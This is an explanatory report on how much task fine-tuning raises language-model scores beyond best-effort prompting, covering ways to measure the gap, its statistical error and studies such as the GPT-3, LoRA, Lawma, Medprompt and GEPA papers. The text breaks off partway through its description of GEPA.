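# How much task fine-tuning raises scores beyond best-effort prompting

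## What is being compared, and how the gap is measured

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text it is given. Its output depends on that text, called the prompt, and on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. People can try to raise the model's score on a task by prompting, which changes only the prompt, or by fine-tuning, which changes the weights through further training on examples of the task or on rewards for doing it well.

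Researchers have compared fine-tuning with prompting since 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 drew attention to how much a model could learn from a few examples in its prompt. They still disagree about what fine-tuning adds once the prompt is good. Some experiments show a large gap, while in others careful prompting closes it. Another view is that the gap mostly reflects task familiarity, meaning how much the model has already trained on material resembling the task. Some of this disagreement arises because people measure different things and call them by the same name.

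A prompt affects only the request that includes it, whereas fine-tuning changes the model's weights and so affects every later request. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights, or a vendor willing to train the model on a customer's behalf, along with either solved examples or an automatic way to score the model's attempts.

### From a bare instruction to an automatic search

*AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) tests how well language models sort people's German-language answers about why they take part in surveys into categories such as fun, helping science and no reason at all. The simplest prompt gives the model an answer and the list of categories and tells it to pick one. This is a zero-shot prompt because it contains no solved examples. A few-shot prompt adds a handful of answers with their correct categories, and a many-shot prompt adds hundreds or thousands. The model then tends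 to follow the pattern in the examples even though its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. Few-shot prompts gave the best overall results of any prompt in the survey experiment, but a short description of the categories worked better for some combinations of model and category.

In chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and everything it has already written becomes input for the next token. If it writes down an intermediate sum, it can therefore use that sum in the next step.

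A model's answers to the same question vary randomly, so repeated sampling with a vote asks the question many times and takes the most common answer. On a yes-or-no question, voting helps if the model is right in more than half of its attempts. If it is right in 60% of attempts, the majority of 11 attempts is right about 75% of the time. If it is right in only 40%, the same vote lowers its accuracy to about 25%.

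The most intensive prompting methods use prompt optimisers, programs that try many instructions and sets of examples, score each on training questions and keep the best. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tested several prompting methods on six models and seven benchmarks, mostly in medicine, mathematics and science. The average score was 60.5% with a plain zero-shot prompt, 61.4% with the same instruction in a more structured template, 66.2% with chain of thought added, and 66.3% after running an optimiser.

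Gains vary widely around these averages. With its best prompt, the small open model Qwen3 4B gained 12.6 points over the plain one, while OpenAI's o3 Mini, which already reasons before it answers, gained 2.3. On a test of medical calculations, chain of thought alone raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 21.0% to 35.3%. An optimiser can also produce a worse prompt than simple chain of thought. On the benchmark MMLU-Pro, where it had only 70 questions to learn from, one optimiser left Llama 3.3 70B at 56.5%, compared with 68.5% for simple chain of thought. In this report, best-effort prompting means that somebody has searched over instructions, examples, reasoning and sampling and kept what worked. By that standard, the search by Aali and colleagues was light, and a heavier one might have found larger gains. It used at most three examples in a prompt, 13 to 16 rounds of optimisation and no voting,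 on models from 2024 and 2025.

### Three terms for training on the task

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce given correct answers. For a prompt *x* with correct answer *y*, each update shifts the weights a little in the direction that reduces the penalty −log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model assigns to that answer. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 when this probability is one half and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as imitation of an expert and notes that it depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations.

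LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way to fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. Training adjusts only the thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, while a typical pair of thin matrices, each 8 numbers wide, has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. LoRA works for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

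In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a reward function scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This requires no example answers to copy. A rollout is one complete attempt together with its score. In a widely used variant, which Jiang and colleagues describe, the model attempts the same question several times and the algorithm compares each score with the group average. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and the comparison provides no training signal. The method therefore works best on tasks that the model can already do some of the time.

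### The gap in points and in errors

The fine-tuning gap is a subtraction:

fine-tuning gap = fine-tuned score − best prompted score

Both scores must come from the same model and the same held-out test, a set of questions used neither in training nor in the search for a prompt. It is easy to break that last condition when searching for a prompt. If a researcher tries fifty prompts on the test and reports the highest score, that score is partly luck, and the measured gap is too small. Aali and colleagues prevented this in their optimisers by using only separate questions to choose prompts.

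Suppose that fine-tuning takes one model from 60% to 80% and another from 90% to 95%. The gaps are 20 points and 5 points, and fine-tuning looks four times as useful for the weaker model. But the weaker model made 40 errors in every hundred questions and now makes 20, while the stronger one made 10 and now makes 5. Both have lost half their errors. The share of errors removed expresses this:

share of errors removed = fine-tuning gap ÷ (100 − best prompted score)

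It comes to 20 ÷ 40 and 5 ÷ 10, or 50% in both cases.

The gap in points measures how many more questions the model answers correctly, which is usually what a user wants to know. But a model that scores 90% with prompting can gain at most 10 points, so the gap tends to shrink as models improve, even if fine-tuning works as well as ever. The share of errors removed accounts for this limit, but it becomes unstable near 100%, where the denominator is only a handful of questions. It also assumes that 100% is attainable, which is false if some of the test's official answers are wrong. Some papers report a third figure, the relative gain, which would be 33% for the move from 60 to 80 and is easily mistaken for a gain in points.

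### Comparisons that look alike

Suppose a small model scores 55% zero-shot, 70% with the best prompt anyone could find, and 80% after fine-tuning, while a much larger model scores 78% with a good prompt. Someone could truthfully report that fine-tuning gained 25 points over zero-shot, that it gained 10 points over the best prompt, or that it put the small model 2 points ahead of the larger one.

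The 10 points are the fine-tuning gap, which is the difference in score between a fine-tuned model and the same model with its original weights and best-effort prompting. Best-effort prompting is the strongest alternative to fine-tuning that leaves the weights unchanged.

The 25 points also come from a single model, but they compare fine-tuning with a bare instruction, and 15 of them were available without any training. The survey experiment measured macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare categories the same weight as common ones. Fine-tuned GPT reached 0.87, which was 0.16 above the same model with few-shot prompting. On the two open models in the experiment, moving from zero-shot to few-shot prompts raised macro F1 by 0.18. A zero-shot baseline can thus inflate the apparent effect of fine-tuning by as much as fine-tuning itself contributes. Even the 0.16 is a gain over few-shot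 prompting, not necessarily over the best prompt.

The 2-point lead over the larger model is useful to a buyer deciding whether a cheap specialised model can replace an expensive general one. It doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the two models also differ in other ways, including size, training data and age. Changing the prompts can also alter the result of such a comparison, without any fine-tuning. With plain prompts on MMLU-Pro, Aali and colleagues measured 44.9% for Qwen3 4B and 64.7% for Llama 3.3 70B, a model about 18 times its size. With the best prompt for each, they scored 68.6% and 68.5%.

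### How large a difference has to be

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that someone might have asked, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the arithmetic. For a test with right-or-wrong marks, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in a score, is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

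where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* the number of questions. For 70% on 200 questions this is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200), or about 3.2 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so the score is compatible with a true ability anywhere from about 64% to 76%.

The gap between two scores includes the noise in both. If the scores are independent, their standard errors combine as √(SE₁² + SE₂²). For a prompted model at 70% and a fine-tuned one at 75%, each tested on its own 200 questions, the combined standard error is about 4.5 points, so the 95% interval for the 5-point gap runs from roughly −4 to +14. Fine-tuning may have helped a great deal or done slight damage. Nor does the result show that prompting has closed the gap. Papers on both sides of this debate could mistake a difference too small to detect for no difference.

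Testing both models on the same questions makes the measured gap much more precise, because some questions are hard for any model and that part of the variation cancels out. Suppose that on the same 200 questions the fine-tuned model gets 14 right that the prompted model missed, and misses 4 that the prompted model got right. The net gain is 10 questions, or 5 points as before, but the standard error falls to about 2.1 points and the interval runs from about 1 to 9. If the fine-tuned model had instead gained 45 questions and lost 35, the net gain would still be 5 points, but the standard error would be back at 4.5. The standard error depends on how often the two models disagree, which can't be worked out from their overall scores alone. Two versions of one model usually agree on many questions, so this method is well suited to measuring the fine-tuning gap.

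Scores also vary because a model may answer the same question differently on another run. Averaging scores over several runs reduces this noise without changing the expected score, whereas voting changes the model's final answers. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) estimated the smallest significant difference between two models scoring near 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The threshold was 11 points for separate scores, 8 when the analysis compared the models question by question, and 2 to 4 when it also averaged over repeated answers.

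Miller uses a stricter standard, the smallest true difference that a test would detect four times out of five. Under his assumptions, that difference is 13.2 points for a test with 198 questions and one answer to each, and 7.5 points with ten answers to each. He calculates that detecting a 3-point difference requires about 1,000 questions, even with no noise in the answers. Related questions, such as several about one passage, provide less information than the same number of independent questions. On the reading test DROP, accounting for this grouping tripled Miller's standard error.

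Published error bars often omit some of this variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. A reported standard error of 3 points should then be between 5 and 7.5. Fine-tuning adds another source of variation, because a second training run with a different random seed produces different weights and perhaps a different score. A single training run is not enough to estimate the size of that effect.

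### Why evaluators care

Safety evaluators try to establish the most a model could do in the wrong hands, for instance in a cyberattack. They use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to show the ability it has. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, includes fine-tuning, prompting and extra computation at answer time, in the amounts a motivated bad actor would use. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also names both fine-tuning and prompt engineering. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives prompts, tools, repeated attempts and arrangements of one or more models as examples of techniques, but not fine-tuning. If fine-tuning raises scores far beyond best-effort prompting on dangerous tasks, an evaluator who only prompts will understate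 what somebody able to train the model could get out of it. However, a gain from fine-tuning may be partly skill that the training has newly taught, and *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy alone does not separate new skill from ability the model already had.

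## The case that fine-tuning adds a large margin

People who favour fine-tuning argue that labelled examples give a model information that no instruction conveys. The Supreme Court Database, which political scientists use to study American judges, sorts every decision into one of 14 issue areas. One case involved a man convicted in Los Angeles for wearing a jacket with an obscene slogan against the military draft. A careful reader could defend more than one label for it, since the areas include criminal procedure, due process and the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A few hundred labelled decisions show how the database's coders made such choices, even if nobody wrote the rule down. They also show how common each category is and what form the answer should take. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls fine-tuning "an underutilized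 resource" in empirical legal work.

If this view is right, a model should score much higher after fine-tuning than it does with a good prompt, and a modest number of labeled examples should be enough to produce that gain.

### GPT-3 against fine-tuned systems

When GPT-3 appeared in 2020, language models were ordinarily fine-tuned for each task, which usually took thousands of labelled examples and sometimes hundreds of thousands. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested how well the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 could do without fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks chosen to be hard for the fine-tuned models of the time. Each prompt contained 32 solved examples, about as many as would reliably fit.

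They compared the results with two sets of fine-tuned scores. One came from BERT-Large, a Google model with roughly 300 million weights, after training on 125,000 SuperGLUE examples. The other was made up of the best published score on each task, which for some tasks came from T5, a Google model with 11 billion weights. The figures are accuracies in percent, and the average also includes a second measure on three of the tasks.

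| Task | What the model has to decide | GPT-3, few-shot | BERT-Large, fine-tuned | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Whether the answer to a question about a passage is yes or no | 76.4 | 77.4 | 91.0 |
| CB | Whether a text implies a claim, contradicts it or does neither | 75.6 | 83.6 | 96.9 |
| COPA | Which of two sentences is the likelier cause or effect | 92.0 | 70.6 | 94.8 |
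| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 69.0 | 71.7 | 92.5 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4 | 69.6 | 76.1 |
| WSC | What a pronoun refers to | 80.1 | 64.6 | 93.8 |
| MultiRC | Which of several answers about a passage are right | 30.5 | 24.1 | 62.3 |
| ReCoRD | Which name fills a gap in a sentence about a news story | 90.2 | 71.3 | 92.5 |
| Average | | 71.8 | 69.0 | 89.0 |

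GPT-3 beat BERT-Large on four of the eight tasks and needed fewer than eight examples per task to overtake its average score, but it lost to the best fine-tuned system on all eight. The margin was under 3 points on COPA and ReCoRD but almost 27 on WiC, where GPT-3 scored no better than chance. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the WiC prompt without success, while BERT-Large, a model several hundred times smaller, reached 69.6% after fine-tuning. They noticed that GPT-3 seemed weak on tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text, which would also explain its low scores on RTE and CB.

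These differences don't measure the gain from fine-tuning, because Brown and colleagues left fine-tuning GPT-3 to future work. The models also differ in design, since BERT reads a passage in both directions at once while GPT-3 reads from left to right. That may matter when comparing two sentences, so the failure on WiC could be due to the model as much as to the prompt.

### The same model, prompted and trained

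Hu and colleagues (2021) made the missing comparison a year later in *LoRA*, the paper that introduced the lightweight form of fine-tuning described above. An appendix titled "Large language models still need parameter updates" compares few-shot GPT-3 with fine-tuned GPT-3 on two tasks.

The first, MNLI, gives the model two sentences and asks whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing would score 33.3%. GPT-3 scored 40.6% with six solved examples in the prompt, two for each answer, and 89.5% after fine-tuning on the full training set of 392,000 examples. Fine-tuning therefore added 48.9 points and cut errors by 82%. On the second task, RTE, which has only about 2,500 training examples, it raised the score from 69.0% to 85.4%, a gain of 16.4 points that cut errors by 53%. So GPT-3 either already had the ability to compare sentences or could acquire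 it with training.

Both gaps are probably larger than what fine-tuning adds to best-effort prompting. Six examples is few for a model whose prompts could typically hold 10 to 100. Hu and colleagues tuned the learning rate for every training method and reported the best validation score from each run, but they describe no comparable search for a prompt. Their prompted RTE score is Brown and colleagues' figure from the official test set, while the fine-tuned score comes from the validation set. MNLI and RTE are also both sentence-comparison tasks, the kind on which few-shot GPT-3 was weakest. GPT-3 scored 92.0% on COPA with prompting alone, so fine-tuning could have added at most 8 points there.

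The same paper has early evidence on how many labels training needs. With 100 MNLI examples, GPT-3 scored 60.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 63.8% after LoRA. With 1,000 examples, ordinary fine-tuning reached 85.8%. The first thousand labels therefore produced 45 points of the 49-point gain, and the other 391,000 added fewer than 4.

Hu and colleagues also tried a method between prompting and fine-tuning, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a set of numerical vectors that go into the input alongside the words. On MNLI, this reached only 37.6% with 100 examples but 88.6% with the full training set, within a point of ordinary fine-tuning. So on that task, with enough labeled examples, changing only the input could achieve nearly all of what fine-tuning did. On WikiSQL, where the model turns questions into database queries, the best result with such vectors was 63.1%,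 against 73.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. These results do not show that a person could write an equally good prompt, because an instruction in plain words is much more restricted than a set of numbers that can take any value.

They then looked at what LoRA had changed inside GPT-3. In one layer they examined, the update amplified, by a factor of about 20, a few patterns that were already present in the original weights but played little part there. They suggest that training brings out features the model had learned but not emphasised. If so, part of the gap would be ability that was present before fine-tuning.

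*BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) extends the comparison to all of SuperGLUE, so a selective choice of tasks cannot explain its result. DeBERTa, a model with 1.5 billion weights that people normally fine-tune, averaged 68.4% with one example in the prompt, close to GPT-3's 68.9% under the same conditions. The published score for fine-tuned DeBERTa is more than 20 points higher. The prompts were again second-hand, written by Brown and colleagues for GPT-3.

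### Lawma and its 260 legal tasks

*Lawma* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that fine-tuning adds a large margin. Legal scholars who study thousands of court decisions used to pay research assistants to label them, and many now prompt a commercial model instead. The team wanted to know whether prompting was the best available method.

The CaselawQA benchmark draws on two databases in which experts had already labelled the decisions of the US Supreme Court and the federal courts of appeals. It has 260 tasks, nearly all of them new to machine learning research. Some are simple, such as naming the general subject of a case, while others take judgement, such as deciding whether a ruling was liberal or conservative. The researchers split 24,916 cases into training, validation and test sets, so that no model could train on a case that appeared in the test. They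 also removed some examples of the most common answer wherever it dominated a task, so always giving that answer scores at most 50% on any task and 40% on average.

Every prompt contained a description of the task, the court's opinion, a multiple-choice question and an instruction to think step by step. The descriptions closely follow the databases' own documentation. For example, in the prompt about whether the Supreme Court overruled one of its precedents, the description includes the rule that language calling a precedent "disapproved" counts, but merely distinguishing a precedent does not.

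With such prompts, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, scored 59%. Models with around 70 billion weights scored 70 or 71%, GPT-4o 74%, GPT-4.5 76% and DeepSeek R1 77%. The best prompted model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 78%. Lawma 8B, a small Llama model that the team fine-tuned on all 260 tasks at once, scored 87%.

The paper's main text gives the base model as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which scored 59%, but its appendix still names the older Llama 3 8B Instruct. Hugging Face's model card, *Lawma 8B*, gives the older model as the base of the version released in 2024. An April 2025 revision by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues again gives Llama 3.1, so 59% and 87% are very probably the same model's scores before and after fine-tuning. If so, fine-tuning raised the score by 28 points over this prompt and cut errors by 68%. The main test set has 10,000 questions, so chance variation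 in each score is below half a point by Miller's formula, though somewhat larger if several questions concern the same opinion.

The 9-point lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from a comparison between different models in early 2025, and prompted models have improved a great deal since then. Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), which reports scores on a different collection of legal tasks, ranked Claude Fable 5 first in October 2026 with 88.56%.

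The improvement varied widely across tasks. Lawma 8B beat Claude on seven of the ten tasks that the team singled out as important to legal scholars, and matched it on the other three. One task is to read a Supreme Court opinion and determine whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative. Claude did no better on it than always giving the most common answer, and Lawma 8B beat Claude by 30 points. On another task, which asks where a case began, Lawma 8B led by 20 points. Without fine-tuning, Llama 3.3 70B failed to beat always giving the most common answer by a significant margin on 88 of the 260 tasks.

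### How many labels it takes

Lawma 8B learned from about 500,000 labelled examples, or nearly 2,000 per task, so its 87% score is weak evidence of what a scholar could do with a few hundred labels. To test smaller training sets, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each of the ten highlighted tasks, using 10, 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 examples. For each task and size, they trained five models on different random selections, for 300 models in all. Hundreds of examples were typically enough to match or beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet on seven of the ten tasks, and accuracy was still rising at 1,000.

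Claude was tested on only 100 examples per task to save money. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error on 100 questions is 4.6 points, so a real difference in either direction could have gone undetected in some of the seven matches.

Fewer labeled examples appeared to be enough in earlier results. The first submission of *Lawma* (2025) compared the small model with GPT-4, and the small model matched or beat it on six of the ten tasks with 50 examples, on eight with 250, and on all ten with 1,000. The small model needs more examples to match a stronger prompted model. The paper's summary of how many examples are needed also rose, from "a few dozen to a few hundred" in the conference version to "a few hundred to a thousand" in the April revision.

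Even a thousand labels can be practical to collect. The authors estimate that an assistant can label dozens of examples an hour, so several hundred would take a few days. Labels made for other purposes may also help. On seven of the ten highlighted tasks, a model trained for one pass through the data for all 260 tasks beat one trained only on the task in question. The authors think the tasks overlap enough for training on one to help with another.

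### From 135 million to 70 billion weights

The team fine-tuned models of several sizes on the same data. The smallest, with 135 million weights, scored 77%, about the same as prompted Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Scores rose to 82% with 360 million weights, 85% with 1 billion, 86% with 3 billion and 87% with 8 billion. Making the model about 60 times larger added 10 points, and half of that gain came from the increase to 360 million weights. In the April revision, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report 82 to 83% for the smallest model and 88% for a newly added model with 70 billion weights.

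Model size affected the prompted scores much more than the fine-tuned ones. In the first submission, where the models answered without reasoning first, fine-tuning raised Llama 3 8B Instruct from 45% to 82% and Llama 3 70B Instruct from 60% to 83%. It added about 37 points for the smaller model and 23 for the larger, mainly because the larger model had a higher prompted score. Two sizes from one model family are too few to establish a trend.

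### What carries over to other tasks

Training on one court's cases improved a model's accuracy on another's, but much less than training on both, which suggests that the labels taught more than general legal reasoning. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the appeals court tasks alone, its accuracy on the Supreme Court tasks rose by 18.8 points, to 51.6%. Lawma 8B, which was trained on both, scored 82.4% on the Supreme Court tasks.

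The 18.8-point gain was a peak, reached a fifth of the way through training. The model then got worse and levelled off at 11.3 points above its starting score. The peak was identified from the Supreme Court scores, so someone without those labels would not have known when to stop. The starting score was also very low. Hugging Face's model card lists Llama 3 8B Instruct at 32.8% on the Supreme Court tasks, barely above the 31.5% from always choosing the most common answer. Part of the gain may come from learning to read a long opinion and pick one of the listed letters, which a better prompt might also have achieved.

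In the April revision, the same experiment raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 50% to 64% on the Supreme Court tasks, still 16 points behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 25 behind Lawma 8B. Further training on legal documents, without aiming at any particular task, helped less. SaulLM 54B, which was trained this way, scored 47%, only 4 points above the general model it was built from. Most of Lawma's gain therefore seems to be specific to these databases and their coding conventions, as advocates of fine-tuning would expect.

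### The prompts that nobody tuned

The main objection to the Lawma result is that its authors used one prompt template for every model, without tuning it for particular tasks or models. In a footnote to the first submission of *Lawma*, they accept that the choice of prompt can have a significant effect on legal tasks and that more involved prompting can raise scores. They decided against it because tuning takes time and knowledge of each task, and they had 260 tasks. The 59% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct therefore comes from a sensible but untuned prompt with reasoning, and some of the 28 points may be due to the prompt.

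Their other experiments give some idea of how large that part is. In one, adding an instruction to think step by step to a plain prompt raised Llama 3 8B Instruct from 50.3% to 52.9% and Llama 3 70B Instruct from 62.3% to 64.0%, while Lawma 8B scored 85.5% on the same measure. Models that reason at length before answering also fell short of Lawma 8B, with o3-mini at its high setting scoring 71% and DeepSeek R1 77%.

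Solved examples helped only the smallest models. The team put 15 examples into the prompts of four Llama models, the most that would fit because court opinions are long. This worked better than chain of thought for models with up to 3 billion weights but worse for those with 8 billion or more, and Llama 3.3 70B gained nothing from the examples. GPT-4's prompt had room for only three examples. They changed its accuracy from 62.0% to 60.4%, a difference well within chance, but lowered its accuracy on the Supreme Court tasks from 59.2% to 50.5%. The team thinks the three examples misled GPT-4, because most tasks have more than three possible answers and it often chose one of the three it had just seen.

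Aali and colleagues' largest average gain from better prompting was 12.6 points, for the small model Qwen3 4B. As a rough comparison, if a search for prompts had raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score by as much, a gap of about 15 points would remain. That gain is a generous estimate for Llama, because much of Qwen's gain came from chain of thought, which the 59% score already includes. But other tests or a heavier search could give larger gains.

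The few-shot results are weaker evidence than they look. The 15 examples showed only the right answers, with no reasoning, because someone would have had to collect the reasoning for every task. But a model can write the reasoning itself, and a program can keep the attempts that end in the right label. The team did not try this or report any voting over repeated answers. Also, 28% of the tasks have more than ten possible answers, so 15 randomly chosen examples would leave some answers out. Because the prompted model was given 15 labels and Lawma 8B was trained on thousands, the experiment can't separate the benefit of changing the weights from the benefit of having more labels.

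Other legal studies also favour fine-tuning, but they too compare different models, so the same doubt applies. *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023) tested whether models could identify which of two styles of reasoning a judge had used, which even highly trained annotators find difficult. LEGAL-BERT, a small model trained on legal text, gave the best results, and the paper concluded that few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting may not suit such tasks without fine-tuning. In *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026), a specialised system scored 0.68, compared with 0.61 for the best general models.

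Agreement between human coders weakens the claim that no instruction can convey what the labels contain. The databases' makers measured how often two coders gave the same answer. On one question about the ideological direction of an appeals court ruling, the coders agreed 94% of the time, while Lawma 8B matched the recorded label 80.5% of the time. Across the appeals court tasks, Lawma 8B averaged 7.6 points below the coders' agreement. The coders had evidently learned the convention from documentation and whatever training they received, and they applied it more reliably than a model that had seen thousands of labels. Instructions can therefore convey much of this knowledge to a reader able to use them. The prompted models in early 2025 often couldn't, at least with the instructions they were given, and on the hardest tasks some did no better than always giving the same answer.

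## The case that good prompting closes the gap

People who favour prompting reply that most reported gaps come from comparing careful training with careless prompts. The GPT-3 and Lawma results partly support this, since neither team reported searching for better prompts. Training is itself a search, because it adjusts the weights many times, and researchers usually try several settings and keep the version that does best on validation questions. An unrevised prompt has had no such search.

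Advocates of prompting also argue that a better prompt should be enough. A large model's original training covered most subjects, so for many tasks the difficulty is getting the model to use what it has already learned. Where a task depends on a private convention, such as the coding rules of the Supreme Court Database, someone can work out the rule from labelled examples and write it into the prompt. Labels would then be as useful for writing prompts as for training. If this is right, the fine-tuning gap should shrink towards zero as people put more work into the prompt.

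### Chain of thought against a fine-tuned GPT-3

An early reversal came on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, most of which take several steps. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 7,500 of these problems with worked solutions, and it solved roughly a third of the test problems. They then trained a second model, a verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each test problem and the system submitted the one the verifier rated highest, which raised the score to 55%.

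Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, beat the fine-tuned system's score of 55% without training on the task. They gave PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, a prompt containing eight solved problems with the reasoning written out, and it scored 57%. When the examples gave only the answers, PaLM scored 18%, so a comparison using that prompt would have put the fine-tuned system 37 points ahead.

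The 2-point lead is statistically a tie, because with 1,319 test problems the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points. PaLM also had three times as many weights as GPT-3, but it had only one attempt at each problem, while the fine-tuned system had 100. Later in 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues sampled 40 solutions from PaLM for each problem and chose the most common answer, which raised its score to 74%.

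The closest this work comes to a same-model comparison is less favorable to prompting. Wei and colleagues gave the same kind of prompt to a later version of GPT-3, which scored 47%. That is well above the original GPT-3 after fine-tuning alone, but 8 points below GPT-3 with the verifier. The two versions still have different weights, since OpenAI had trained the later one further to follow instructions.

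### Medprompt

A year later, prompting overtook fine-tuned models in medicine. MedQA has 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Med-PaLM 2, a version of PaLM 2 that Google had fine-tuned on medical questions, including part of MedQA's training data, held the top score of 86.5%. GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five fixed examples in its prompt. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% with a three-part prompting method called Medprompt.

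The first part chooses new examples for every question. A small model converts each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar questions get similar lists. For each test question, the program finds the five training questions with the closest embeddings and puts them in the prompt with their answers. A question about a runner's rib pain might come with solved questions about muscles and breathing, whereas a fixed prompt would use the same five examples for every question.

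In the second part, GPT-4 writes reasoning for those examples. The program has GPT-4 work through each training question and discards the example if GPT-4's final answer differs from the official one. Some faulty reasoning will still reach a correct answer and pass, but no one has to write explanations by hand. The 15-example prompts in the Lawma experiments lacked this step of adding reasoning.

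The third part is a vote. GPT-4 is slightly more likely to pick options in certain positions, whatever they contain, so the program runs each question five times, shuffling the options each time, and takes the most common answer.

Written-out reasoning added 3.4 points on MedQA, while the solved examples and the shuffled vote added 2.2 each. Nori and colleagues warn that these numbers depend on the order in which they added the parts, since a vote may help less once the reasoning is good. Using more computation, with 20 examples and 11 votes, raised the score only slightly, to 90.6%.

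They also compared GPT-4's reasoning with examples that clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2. With five fixed examples and no vote, GPT-4 scored 83.8% using the clinicians' reasoning and 86.9% using its own. The experts' prompt was therefore not the best available, so a sensible hand-written template may not show the limit of what prompting can do.

Trying many prompts can accidentally tailor them to the test questions, so Nori and colleagues set aside a random 20% of each dataset and did not look at it until the end. Medprompt averaged 91.3% on these questions and 90.6% on the rest. On eight exam datasets outside medicine, in subjects such as law, accounting and electrical engineering, it beat a zero-shot prompt by an average of 7.3 points, about the same as its 7.1-point gain on the medical datasets.

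The choice of prompt determined which system appeared better. On MedQA, GPT-4 was 5 points behind Med-PaLM 2 when prompted with five fixed examples, but almost 4 points ahead with Medprompt, making 27% fewer errors than Med-PaLM 2. The size of the lead varied across the nine datasets. GPT-4 with Medprompt was 6.8 points ahead on a large set of Indian medical entrance questions, but it tied on one dataset and led on another by only one question in 500.

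The PaLM and GPT-4 results both compare a prompted model with a different model that had been fine-tuned, so neither measures a fine-tuning gap. GPT-4 may have been better at medical questions than PaLM 2 before any fine-tuning or special prompting. Med-PaLM 2 also combined fine-tuning with an elaborate prompting scheme that could take 44 calls to the model for one question. Measuring the gap would require fine-tuning GPT-4 on the same medical questions. Nori and colleagues did not do this, and they suggest that fine-tuning might add to what prompting achieves. Their work does show that better prompting can raise a fixed model's score by almost 9 points on a professional exam, more than the distance between the leading systems of the time.

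### What happened when the model reasoned by itself

Medprompt's advantage lasted less than a year. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024), the model scored 96.0% on MedQA with a minimal zero-shot prompt. It also scored 98.2% on 275 questions from a Japanese licensing exam that was too recent to be in its training data, compared with 92.7% for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt.

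They then tried the parts of Medprompt separately on o1-preview. Adding five solved examples lowered its MedQA score, and examples slightly lowered its average score across the benchmarks. A more detailed task description helped a little. Voting over several answers and telling the model to reason for longer both helped on every benchmark. Running all of MedQA cost roughly $500 with o1-preview and a five-way vote, compared with about $50 for GPT-4o with Medprompt, which scored 92%.

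This sequel fits the claim that a strong general model needs no training on the task, since o1-preview beat earlier specialised systems with only a bare instruction. But it also weakens part of the case for prompting, because o1-preview had learned in training to do most of what Medprompt did through the prompt, and did it better. OpenAI's training for o1 was general, so the result isn't direct evidence about fine-tuning on medical questions. It does show that prompting techniques go out of date. By late 2024, a best-effort prompt for a reasoning model no longer contained the examples that had helped GPT-4, and anyone who measured the gap with a 2023 recipe might have lowered the prompted model's score without knowing it.

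### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

The best evidence for this view comes from an experiment that prompts and trains the same model. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) criticize reinforcement learning for reducing each attempt at a task to one number, the reward. A single attempt can produce pages of text, including the model's reasoning, its search queries and the error messages it received. A language model could read this text and work out what went wrong.

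GEPA is a prompt optimiser built on that idea. It works on systems that may call a language model several times, each time with a different prompt. For example, the system for HotpotQA, a test whose questions require several Wikipedia articles, searches with the original question, summarises what it finds, writes a second query for what is missing, and so on. Each prompt starts as a single line. The one for the second search is just an instruction to produce a query from the question and the summary.

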